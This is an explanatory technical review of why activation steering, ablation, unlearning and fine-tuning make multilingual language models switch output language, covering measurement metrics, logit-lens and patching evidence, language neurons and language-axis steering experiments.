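# Why interventions on internal representations make language models switch languages

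## What language switching is and how it is measured

A language model switches languages when it writes in a language that neither the prompt nor the instructions call for. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2 model on invented personal profiles in five languages, then trained it to forget some of the English answers. When they asked the model in English about the education level of Melanie Ball, one of the invented people, it answered in Chinese.

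The forgetting procedure included no reference to Chinese. Unplanned switches also appear after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and researchers can deliberately change a model's output language by changing its internal activations. These procedures work in different ways, so the switches that follow them may have different causes.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. In a multilingual model, tokens from every language sit side by side in that vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026)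 sets out:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward term works on each position alone. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector (the step LN below), multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

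$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

It then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. No separate step fixes the language, so Chinese and English tokens are both possible at every position. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which the next word after "the quick brown" is "fox" with a probability of 36.5% and 狐狸, the Chinese word for fox, with a probability of 14.1%. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which sharpens the distribution, reduces the probability of the Chinese word to 3.3%.

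Real switches seem to happen where the next-token distribution is flat. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese responses from Cohere's Command R and found nine points where the model switched to English. The distribution's entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, averaged 1.23 at those points and 0.36 elsewhere. Nine cases are few, but they suggest that an intervention may cause a switch just by flattening the distribution, or slightly raising the probability of a few foreign tokens, at one vulnerable position, without changing how the model represents language more broadly.

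### Changing activations and changing weights

An intervention is any change someone makes to a model's activations or weights. Weights are the numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations, including the residual stream, are the values the model computes afresh for each text.

Steering changes activations. It adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream while the model runs:

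$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers usually find $v$ by comparing activations on contrasting texts. Ablation also acts on activations, but takes something away. In the version that Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, uses, $d$ is a direction of length one and $\mu$ is the average activation:

$$h' = h - ((h-\mu)\cdot d)\,d$$

This sets the activation's component along $d$ to its average value and leaves everything orthogonal to $d$ unchanged. Neither procedure changes the weights, so the model returns to its original behavior as soon as the intervention stops. Since a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model, Srivastav also runs a matched random control, a push of the same size in a random direction.

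Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new examples, which makes the text in those examples more probable. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make the model forget something. The simplest version that Hwang and colleagues tried, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the answers the model should forget. A variant called gradient difference also raises the probability of answers it should keep.

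Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, also changes weights. A program checks each answer the model writes and assigns a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. Training then reinforces the rewarded answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. They don't depend on the language of the reasoning that leads to the answer unless developers add a language consistency reward.

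### Switching, mixing and drift

The definition of switching depends heavily on what a prompt "calls for". A question in Turkish calls for an answer in Turkish, even if the user does not ask for one. An English prompt that ends "Respond in French" calls for French, so an English reply would be a switch. A requested translation is therefore not a switch.

Language mixing is the use of more than one language within a single reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must count the numbers up to 100 divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model finds the least common multiple in English, checks the multiples of 60 in Chinese, and returns to English for the answer. The paper defines mixing more broadly, to include any reasoning in a language other than the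 prompt's. A trace written entirely in English after an Arabic question therefore counts as mixing under the paper's definition, but only as switching under the narrower one.

Language drift is an increase in language switching or mixing after an intervention, compared with the same model before it. The comparison is essential because many models switch languages without any intervention. Marchisio and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct never answered Korean prompts wholly in Korean and tended to answer in English. The base model, before instruction tuning, answered wholly in Korean 98.8% of the time. If an experimenter steered the Instruct model and it answered Korean questions in English, those answers alone would not show that steering caused the switch.

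Newer models also switch languages, and not always into English. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 English questions that contained some Chinese noun phrases. Although the grammar was English throughout, the model answered in English only 8.8% of the time.

Prompts like these imitate human code-switching, bilingual people's ordinary habit of alternating languages in conversation. One language, which linguists call the matrix language, usually supplies the grammar, and the other supplies words or phrases. Speakers do this by choice and their listeners understand it, so a model that matches a user's mixed style has not made an error. Marchisio and colleagues call erroneous alternation "language confusion", and later papers have mostly adopted the term.

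Borrowed words, formulas, names and quotations are harder to classify. A borrowed word is not a switch if ordinary writers of the language use it, as when a Japanese user asks for an article about "AI" in Latin letters. Where borrowing ends is partly a matter of choice, so *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules, one that treats English words as neutral and one that treats every English word as an error. A formula belongs to no language. A proper name may keep its spelling in every language, and Hwang and colleagues left the names in their profiles in English in all five languages so that the model would not take a translated name for another person. Whether a quotation counts as a switch depends on the task. A user who asks in English how *Don Quixote* begins in the original is asking for Spanish.

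A fluent answer in the user's own language is an even harder case when the user has not named that language. If a Korean speaker writes a prompt entirely in English and gets a good answer in Korean, the answer may be welcome, but it is a switch because nothing in the prompt gave a reason to use Korean. A prompt that contains both languages may imply which one to use without stating it. Users stated the language they wanted in only 45 of the 335 Korean–English chatbot conversations that Oh and colleagues examined. To build their test, the researchers had native speakers judge which language a user would expect. These annotators expected summaries and explanations to be in the language of the instruction, and edited drafts to stay in the language of the draft. No automatic detector can make this judgment, because it needs the expected language as an input before it can count departures from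 it.

### Measures of output language

The coarsest measure gives each response one language label. Oh and colleagues split a response into sentences, label each sentence with the text classifier fastText, and use the majority label for the whole response. This keeps names and technical terms from changing the label, but it also misses a stray Russian sentence in a Korean answer, so they had to count such cases separately.

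The Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues released in 2024, works at a finer grain. It covers 15 languages with 2,600 prompts that expect an answer in their own language and 4,500 English prompts that request another one. The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language:

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}$$

where $R$ is the set of responses and $E_L$ the set with at least one wrong line. A word-level pass rate then looks for isolated foreign words in the responses that survive. The two have to go together. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in clean Arabic, its line-level rate is 1% and its word-level rate a perfect 100%. The benchmark therefore also reports their harmonic mean, here about 2%.

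The word-level check looks only for English dictionary words in languages with non-Latin scripts, and only for characters from outside the script in Latin-script languages. Choo and colleagues show a Korean answer from Llama 3.1 8B containing Ukrainian words that this check would miss. Their version tests whether each character belongs to the target language's character set, so it would catch the Ukrainian but still miss most Spanish words in a German sentence.

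Pass rates also say little about degree, since one wrong line fails a response as surely as fifty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, objected to this and proposed a score based on the whole distribution of detected languages:

$$H_C = \sum_{x \in A}(1-p(x))\log\frac{1}{p(x)} \;+\; \sum_{x \in B}p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of language $x$, $A$ is the set of expected languages, and $B$ is the set of unexpected ones. On the benchmark, $A$ included both the language of the instruction and the language requested for the answer. So when an English prompt asks for German and the model replies in English, the reply counts as expected, even though this is one of the most common failures.

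Wang and colleagues use ordinary entropy for reasoning traces. They label each line with fastText, mark lines with confidence below 0.5 as unknown, and compute $H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ over the shares. A trace that is 50% English, 20% French and 30% Chinese has an entropy of 1.03 with natural logarithms. A trace in a single language has an entropy of zero, even if it is the wrong language. Entropy can therefore track mixing but not switching. A model that moved from half English to all English on Arabic questions would appear to improve.

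Experiments on steering between English and Chinese often count characters instead. Srivastav measures the share of generated characters that are Chinese, which needs no classifier and works on fragments of any length. This share understates how much of the content is in Chinese, because Chinese uses fewer characters to say the same thing. "This person graduated from high school" has 33 letters, and its Chinese equivalent, 这个人毕业于高中, has eight characters, so a reply that gave the sentence once in each language would score about 20%. Japanese text would also raise the share, because it uses many Chinese characters. The share stays at zero when an English answer turns into Spanish, so for that pair Srivastav used the probability that a classifier, langid, assigns to the target language.

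The N-Mix score of Hwang and colleagues tries to measure degree within a sentence. It cuts the sentence into all its overlapping fragments of $n$ units (n-grams), runs a detector called Lingua on each, and reports the percentage whose language differs from that of the question:

$$\text{N-Mix}(S_n) = \frac{100}{|S_n|}\sum_{s \in S_n} \mathbb{I}[\text{Detect}(s) \neq \text{QueryLang}]$$

$S_n$ is the set of fragments, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. The final score averages the results for $n$ = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Hwang and colleagues left out single units and pairs because the detector was unstable on them.

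In an invented example, a model answers an English question with "This person was born in una ciudad pequeña", which ends in the Spanish for "a small town". The units here are words, and the detector labels a fragment Spanish whenever at least half of its words are Spanish.

| Fragment length | Fragments | Labelled Spanish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 6 | 2 | 33.3 |
| 4 words | 5 | 2 | 40.0 |
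| 5 words | 4 | 1 | 25.0 |
| 6 words | 3 | 1 | 33.3 |

The average is 32.9, close to the true share of Spanish words, 37.5%. But if the detector had resolved ties in favour of English, the same sentence would have scored 19.6. An English sentence with a single Spanish word would score zero under either rule. Hwang and colleagues validated the metric only on answers written entirely in one language, which scored near 0 when they matched the question's language and near 100 when they did not. N-Mix is therefore well suited to complete switches, like the one in the Melanie Ball case, but less precise for partial ones. It also compares the answer only with the question's language, so a correct translation would score 100 even if the user had asked for it.

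All of these measures except the character-based ones inherit the errors of a language detector, and detectors do badly on short fragments. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (*Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, 2026) tested GlotLID, a detector that covers more than 2,000 languages. It gave the right language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words, and it labelled the fragment "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. Marchisio and colleagues try to avoid such errors by running the fastText detector only on lines of more than four words, which means they ignore shorter lines.

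Newer tools do better on code-switched text. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that labels each token separately, with distinct labels for numbers, punctuation and symbols, and whose training data includes loanwords. On ACS, a collection of code-switched text, it reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 88.8, against 53.9 for the best earlier tool. Part of its training data came from the ACS corpus, so a second benchmark, CodeMixBench, probably gives a fairer comparison. The scores there were 87.3 and 64.1. These results may not carry over to steered models, because both benchmarks test only a handful of language pairs and a model that breaks down under steering may not write like a bilingual person.

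If the same detector measures drift by scoring a model's outputs before and after an intervention, its consistent errors largely cancel. But if the intervention also makes the text shorter, more repetitive or more broken, the detector makes more mistakes on the second set of outputs, and the measured rate of switching can rise even though the model has not changed language.

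## How a model represents the language it is writing

A model's activations have to represent both what it is about to write and which language it will use. Researchers have proposed three accounts of how the two are related.

According to the neutral-space account, the model converts text from any language into a shared representation of its meaning, processes that representation in the middle layers, and turns the result into words near the end. If so, activations for a sentence and its translation should become nearly identical halfway through the network, and a classifier trained on those activations should be poor at telling the languages apart.

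In the leaning-space account, languages also share a space, but that space is closer to the dominant language of the training data, usually English. If so, the middle-layer activations during a Chinese task should be closer to English words than to Chinese ones. This bias should be smaller in models with more balanced training data. A model that fails to convert its activations into Chinese at the end should produce English.

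The persistent-language account holds that a model's activations carry information about language at every layer. If so, a classifier should be able to identify the language from any layer's activations, and it should be hard to change an activation's language without disturbing its meaning.

### The logit lens

Much of the evidence for a lean toward English comes from the logit lens. In its final step, a model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn the last vector into token scores. The logit lens applies this step to the vector after an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

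Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave a fifth, *fleur* ("flower"), for the model to translate as 花. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read off the probability of each version at every layer.

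In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word stood out. The distribution was almost uniform, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy fell to one or two bits, and the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The two smaller models behaved similarly. But when the task was just to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word, so even Llama 2 did not always go through an English stage.

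It is tempting to conclude that Llama 2 translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues drew a weaker conclusion, because the lens picks up only part of an activation. A token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's row of $W_U$. Anything in the activation at right angles to all of those rows leaves the scores unchanged, although later layers can still use it. To estimate how strongly an activation $h$ points toward the vocabulary, they compared its angles to the token vectors $u_t$ with the angles among the token vectors themselves, and called the result token energy:

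$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_{t}\,\cos^2(h,u_t)}{\text{mean}_{t,t'}\,\cos^2(u_t,u_{t'})}$$

Token energy stayed near 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English. The activation was therefore only weakly related to any word during the English stage. Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers hold abstract concepts, which lie nearer to English words than to Chinese ones because the training data contained so much English. On this view, "flower" ranks highest because it is the word nearest to the concept, and the model need not have formed an English sentence.

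How English the middle layers look also depends on the probe. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three probes on the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. One was the logit lens. Another, the tuned lens, first adjusts each activation with a transformation trained to predict the last layer's vector. The third, a Gaussian mixture model, doesn't use the vocabulary. It learns which region each language's activations occupy at a given layer, then identifies which region a new activation falls in. On questions in ten non-English languages, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two did. In Llama 3.1, it still showed a strong English signal at layers where the mixture model already favoured the language of the question.

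Bayazit and colleagues could show that these probes disagree but not which one is right, because nobody can observe a "latent language" directly. The tuned lens may find less English simply because it is trained to predict the final, non-English word, which is why Wendler and colleagues had avoided it. The mixture model may partly detect script or tokenization style rather than language.

Comparisons between models are more informative because the probe stays the same. In Bayazit and colleagues' translation tests, English competed strongly with the target language in Llama 2, less in the more multilingual Aya-23, and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen-3 shifted toward English tokens at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models adapted to Japanese. Both results fit the leaning-space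 account, but they are correlations.

### Moving activations between prompts

Activation patching provides causal evidence. Researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and check how the output changes. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used this method in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* and found evidence of concept representations that do not depend on language.

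Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching to find out when language and content each take effect, in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They collected sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the activation from a good run on an unrelated sentence. If the control worked as well, the activation could not have been supplying the sentence's content.

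In Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer Google model, patches from runs with English as the target language began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. The sentence they came from made no measurable difference. Patches began to carry content at layer 17. On a reading test with four options per question, patches from the same question, asked in a language in which the model had answered it correctly, gave an accuracy of 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Patches from other questions never did much better than chance. For most other target languages, patches could change the output language only at layers 22 to 24, and did so less often. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B went through the same stages in the same order, at different depths.

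The English signal took effect before the content did, and it was the same for every sentence. It looks more like a default output language, which later layers may override, than a sign that the model composes its answer in English and then translates it. This supports the idea that the model leans toward English, but also that language and content are at least partly separable.

### Language neurons and language features

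Other researchers have looked for individual neurons that are tied to particular languages. A neuron here is a single unit of a feed-forward layer, active on some inputs and inactive on others. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) measured how often each neuron was active on text in each of 21 languages, scaled each neuron's rates to add up to one, and computed their entropy. With three languages, a neuron active on 60% of Korean tokens, 2% of French tokens and 2% of English tokens would score 0.28, while one equally active on all three would score 1.10. Neurons with the lowest scores count as language neurons if they are active often enough.

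In Llama 3.1 8B, these neurons were concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of 32. At the strictest threshold, Tibetan had 1,492 of them, Chinese 681, Spanish 298 and English 61. The neurons influence the output. When the researchers switched off the English ones and asked questions in English, the model often switched to Spanish or French, and occasionally to Russian.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, found a different layout in MistralMathOctopus 7B, a model fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems in ten languages. The number of language neurons peaked in the early layers, fell almost to zero in the middle and peaked again near the end, much as the neutral-space account predicts. English again had very few, 46 against an average of 613 for the other languages, and switching them off barely affected the model's English answers.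 Zhang and colleagues suspect that the neurons the model relies on for English are active in nearly every language, so the method classifies them as general. If so, the middle layers may look neutral partly because other languages share the components the model uses for English.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks meant to get around this problem. They learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) scored each feature by its average activation in one language minus its average in nine others. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in most languages one feature scored well above the rest. Ablating a language's top two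 features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on other languages. The features respond to context as well as vocabulary. In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature was more active on a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence than on the same noun alone.

A short list of features can miss the signal that controls the output language. When Qian and Scherrer patched whole activations into Gemma 3, 76–97% of outputs were in English. When they changed only the features they had matched to each language, 0–5% were, the same as with no intervention. At layer 15, the 50 most relevant features captured only about half of the English direction, which seems to be spread thinly over many more.

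### Why the methods disagree about layers

The most direct challenge to the neutral-space account is *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, October 2026), which concludes that these features are represented "everywhere". Martins and Dunn fed Llama 3.2 1B 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each with the same meaning in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the activations over each sentence. At the first, middle and last of the model's 16 layers, 98–99% of sentences lay closest to the average for their own language. They also trained a simple classifier to identify about 200 languages. Its F1 score, averaged over languages, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

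*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) plotted activations for one dataset in several languages and found the languages intermixed in the middle layers. A classifier may still be able to tell the languages apart there. A plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two or three and keeps only the most prominent patterns, while a classifier can use a small but consistent difference in any dimension.

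Differences between models explain some of the other disagreements. Gurgurov and colleagues note that the studies reporting language neurons in both early and late layers mostly examined older models. But even measurements on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, point to different layers:

| Method | What it detects | Layers (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching (Qian and Scherrer) | Activations that change the output language | From 13 for English, about 24 for closely related languages |
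| Linear classifier (*CLaS-Bench*) | Any consistent difference between languages | Over 99% accuracy from 14 onward |
| Neuron entropy (Gurgurov and colleagues) | Single neurons that favour a few languages | Mostly 17–28 |
| Logit lens (Gurgurov and colleagues) | Words of the target language | 25–30 |

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering between languages, obtained the classifier result on the instruction-tuned version of the model. The classifier succeeds earlier than the neuron search because it can combine weak cues from the whole activation, whereas the search requires a single highly selective neuron. The logit lens detects a language only once the model is close to writing it. Of the four methods, only patching shows whether the model uses the information, but Qian and Scherrer patched a single token position and could have missed information stored elsewhere.

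Language information probably persists through the middle layers, at least in the small model that Martins and Dunn studied. That rules out the strictest form of the neutral-space account, but it does not show that language and meaning are inseparable. A classifier can predict the language from an activation even if the model encodes language in a direction separate from meaning, and Martins and Dunn accept that language-neutral concepts may exist in the same layers.

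### Confusion points

Even if a model represents the right language until late in the network, a failure in the last few layers at one token could start an unwanted switch. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied confusion points in Llama 3 8B. These are the positions where the first token of an unwanted language appears.

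Across 15 languages on the Language Confusion Benchmark, only 36.5% of the model's responses were in the right language throughout. For each faulty response, the researchers replaced the token at the confusion point with the one that a multilingually tuned version of the same model produced for the same prompt. This raised the rate to 68.9%. The rate rose from 33% to 71% for Arabic, but only from 33% to 50% for Turkish. The tuned model reached 96.8%, so replacing one token often corrects the response, but not always. One English word makes more English likely, so an intervention that changes the language of a single token could change the language of the whole answer.

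Nie and colleagues applied the tuned lens to responses in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese to see where in the network the failures arise. English tokens dominated the top ten predictions in the early and middle layers even when the response was correct, so their dominance there is not itself a sign of failure. In the last few layers, the target language overtook English in correct responses but not in faulty ones. Some difference at the end was inevitable because the researchers had sorted the responses by output language, so the result for the middle layers is more informative.

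They then scored every feed-forward neuron by how much its contribution $v$ raised the log-probability of the unwanted token $w$, where $x$ is the rest of the residual stream at that point:

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid x + v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

The highest-scoring neurons clustered in the final layers. The researchers switched off 100 of them, about 0.02% of the model's feed-forward neurons, and compared three ways of choosing which 100.

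| Neurons switched off | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Those most often among the high scorers | 35.8% |
| Those with the highest total score | 67.1% |
| Those whose score fell most after multilingual tuning | 77.8% |

The last method worked best, perhaps because it spares neurons that both versions of the model need. German rose from 23% to 81%, but Korean only from 24% to 40%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and from 98.4% to 98.2% on sentiment classification. Since the repair only removes something, these late neurons seem to have been pushing the model toward English.

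### Meaning plus language, in three dimensions

A toy example shows how one activation can give an English reading under the logit lens, a Chinese reading under a classifier, and still carry a meaning that is the same in both languages. It simplifies a three-dimensional sketch by Wendler and colleagues. Suppose that an activation is the sum of a meaning part and a language part:

$$h = m + l$$

The first coordinate is positive for the concept of a flower and negative for that of a stone. The second is positive for Chinese words and negative for English ones. The third records which language the answer should be in, with 1 for Chinese and −1 for English. The vocabulary has four tokens:

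- "flower" = (1, −1, 0)
- 花 = (1, 1, 0)
- "stone" = (−1, −1, 0)
- 石 (the Chinese for "stone") = (−1, 1, 0)

In the middle layers of a model translating *fleur* into Chinese, let $m$ = (2, −0.5, 0) represent the concept of a flower with a slight lean toward English, and let $l$ = (0, 0, 1) represent Chinese as the language of the answer. Their sum is (2, −0.5, 1). The lens takes the dot product of this sum with each token's vector, giving 2.5 for "flower" and 1.5 for 花. The third coordinate doesn't affect these scores because every token's vector has a zero there, but a classifier that reads that coordinate identifies the language as Chinese every time.

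The late layers now convert the stored label into a push toward Chinese words, so that $l$ becomes (0, 1.5, 0) and the sum becomes (2, 1, 0). If something erases the label before this happens, the late layers have nothing to convert and the sum stays at (2, −0.5, 0). Leaving out normalisation, the probabilities are:

| Activation | "flower" | 花 | "stone" | 石 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers: (2, −0.5, 1) | 71.8% | 26.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
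| After conversion: (2, 1, 0) | 11.7% | 86.5% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Label erased: (2, −0.5, 0) | 71.8% | 26.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the model writes the right word in the wrong language. An intervention could cause this by removing the label or blocking its conversion, without changing the meaning.

Real models behave much like this in one respect. When the switch is to English, adding a single vector closely approximates replacing the whole activation. Qian and Scherrer tried both in Gemma 3, using the average difference between the good and bad runs as the vector. At layer 16, adding the vector improved the match with the English reference translation by 29.4 points on chrF++, a measure of overlapping characters and words, while replacing the activation improved it by 28.5 points.

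Treating meaning and language as separate parts of an activation is less accurate for large changes, because normalisation ties the two together. Llama 2 rescales every activation to the same length before using it. In the toy model, the activation (2, 1, 0) has a meaning coordinate of 2 and a language coordinate of 1. Rescaling it to a length of one makes the meaning coordinate 0.89. If the language coordinate grows from 1 to 4, the rescaled meaning coordinate is only 0.45, although the original is still 2. A strong enough push toward a language therefore weakens the meaning too.

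A model represents each language along more than one dimension. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in each language's activations, and found fairly few in the first and last few layers and many more in the middle. Languages also share features. Deng and colleagues found that in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, so removing the French features there also removes some Spanish. In some layers, ablating two French features together damaged the model's French more than the two separate ablations combined.

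Experiments that add to a model's activations are least informative for closely related languages. Even when Qian and Scherrer replaced the entire activation at the last token, at most 12% of Norwegian Nynorsk translations turned into Swedish, and 8% of Ukrainian ones into Russian. The choice between such similar languages may depend on earlier tokens, such as the language's name in the prompt, which later layers can still use even when the last token's activation changes.

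## How pushing on a language direction changes the output language

Patching replaces a whole activation, which consists of thousands of numbers, so it doesn't show how much smaller a change would have been enough. Srivastav instead pushed activations along one direction at one layer. The study covers about 1.32 million outputs from seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Every switch in the study was deliberate, so the results show what is sufficient to change a model's output language, but an accidental switch could still have another cause.

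### Finding the language axis

To find the direction, Srivastav ran each model on sentences from United Nations documents in two languages, using 20,000 translated pairs for the smaller models and 10,000 for the larger ones. At every layer, the study kept the activation at the last token of each sentence and subtracted the average over both languages, $\mu$. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, then supplied 150 candidates. Many of these probably reflect topic or sentence length rather than language. Srivastav therefore measured how far apart the two languages lie along each candidate, relative to the spread within each language:

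$$D = \frac{\bar{z}_{\text{target}} - \bar{z}_{\text{source}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is a language's average position along the candidate and $s$ is the typical spread around it. Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's d. The candidate with the largest absolute value becomes the language axis, $d$, a vector of length one that points toward the target language. Steering then uses this axis, and the matched random control replaces it with a random direction:

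$$\text{steering:}\quad h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\, d$$

$$\text{random control:}\quad h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\, r$$

$\Delta$ is the distance between the two languages' averages along the axis. A strength $\alpha$ of 1 therefore moves an average English activation to the Chinese average, and a strength of 5 moves it far past that. Ablation sets an activation's position on the axis to the overall average, halfway between the two languages. In the control, $r$ is a random vector of length one. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to the language axis, so the control moves the activation as far as steering does but hardly moves it along that axis.

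The prompts were single sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of translated texts. The model always output the most probable token and stopped after 40 tokens. In the main experiments, Srivastav steered the last token of the prompt and every token the model generated after it.

### What one direction can do

The clearest results come from Qwen 3.5 2B. When it was steered toward Chinese at layer 18 of 24 with a strength of 5, 99.4% of the characters in its answers to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after a random push of the same size. Steering toward English cut the share of Chinese characters in its answers to Chinese prompts from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random push cut it only to 86.6%. The unsteered share is below 100% because normal Chinese answers contain digits and names in Latin letters. In this model, the switch depends on the direction of the push and not just its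 size.

In some of the larger Qwen models, however, the random control pushes also moved the output substantially toward English. An English answer after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the intervention contained anything related to language, since the push may just have been large enough to disturb the model.

Ablation supports the same conclusion. Removing the language component in the early and middle layers barely changed the share of Chinese in answers to Chinese prompts from its usual 89.0%, perhaps because later layers could recover the language from other tokens or dimensions. Removing it at layer 24, the last, reduced the share to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English. Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English when the signal for Chinese is missing.

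It's unclear whether an activation at the midpoint between the languages makes the model write in English. The results of ablation, which places activations there, suggest that it does. But in one of Srivastav's sample outputs, steering an English prompt toward Chinese at layer 24 with a strength of 0.5 produced a fluent Chinese answer, though this should move an average English activation to the same midpoint. The midpoint may be only approximate, because activations while the model writes may not lie where the United Nations sentences suggest.

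No single layer controls language in every case. In Qwen 3.5 2B, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23, while steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. In each of the four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, at least one combination of layer and steering strength gave complete control in each direction between English and Chinese. Steering toward Chinese was weaker in the 27-billion-parameter model, where Srivastav tested only selected layers.

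The choice of direction also matters. Srivastav compared pushes of matched size along the PCA axis and along the direction from contrastive activation addition, which is the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples. Averaged over the settings tested in Qwen 3.5 2B, pushes along the PCA axis succeeded 24.5% of the time toward Chinese and 47.5% toward English, compared with 11.2% and 25.2% for contrastive activation addition.

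*CLaS-Bench* appears to contradict this, but its PCA method has little in common with Srivastav's. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the difference between averages had a mean score of 84.5 over 32 languages, and PCA only 15.1. The score combines the share of answers in the target language with their relevance to the question. Srivastav's method pools two languages and selects the component that separates them. The benchmark's method takes the main directions of variation within one language, which need not distinguish that language from any other.

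On the same benchmark, steering with the difference between averages also worked for many languages beyond English, Chinese and Spanish, scoring above 90 for 19 of the 32 languages. Its average score was much higher than the 67.7 for an English instruction such as "Respond in German". But it scored 8.5 for Tibetan and 15.6 for Maltese, where the instruction scored 33.5 and 68.7. The model can write some Maltese when asked, so the low Maltese score is at least partly due to the steering vector.

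### Why English is easier to reach

Srivastav counted an output as a success if its score for the target language was at least 0.8 and its repetition rate was below 0.5. The table gives the share of successes across all the layers and strengths tested.

| Model and language pair | Away from English | Toward English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Chinese | 14.7% | 46.2% |
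| Qwen 3.5 9B, Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

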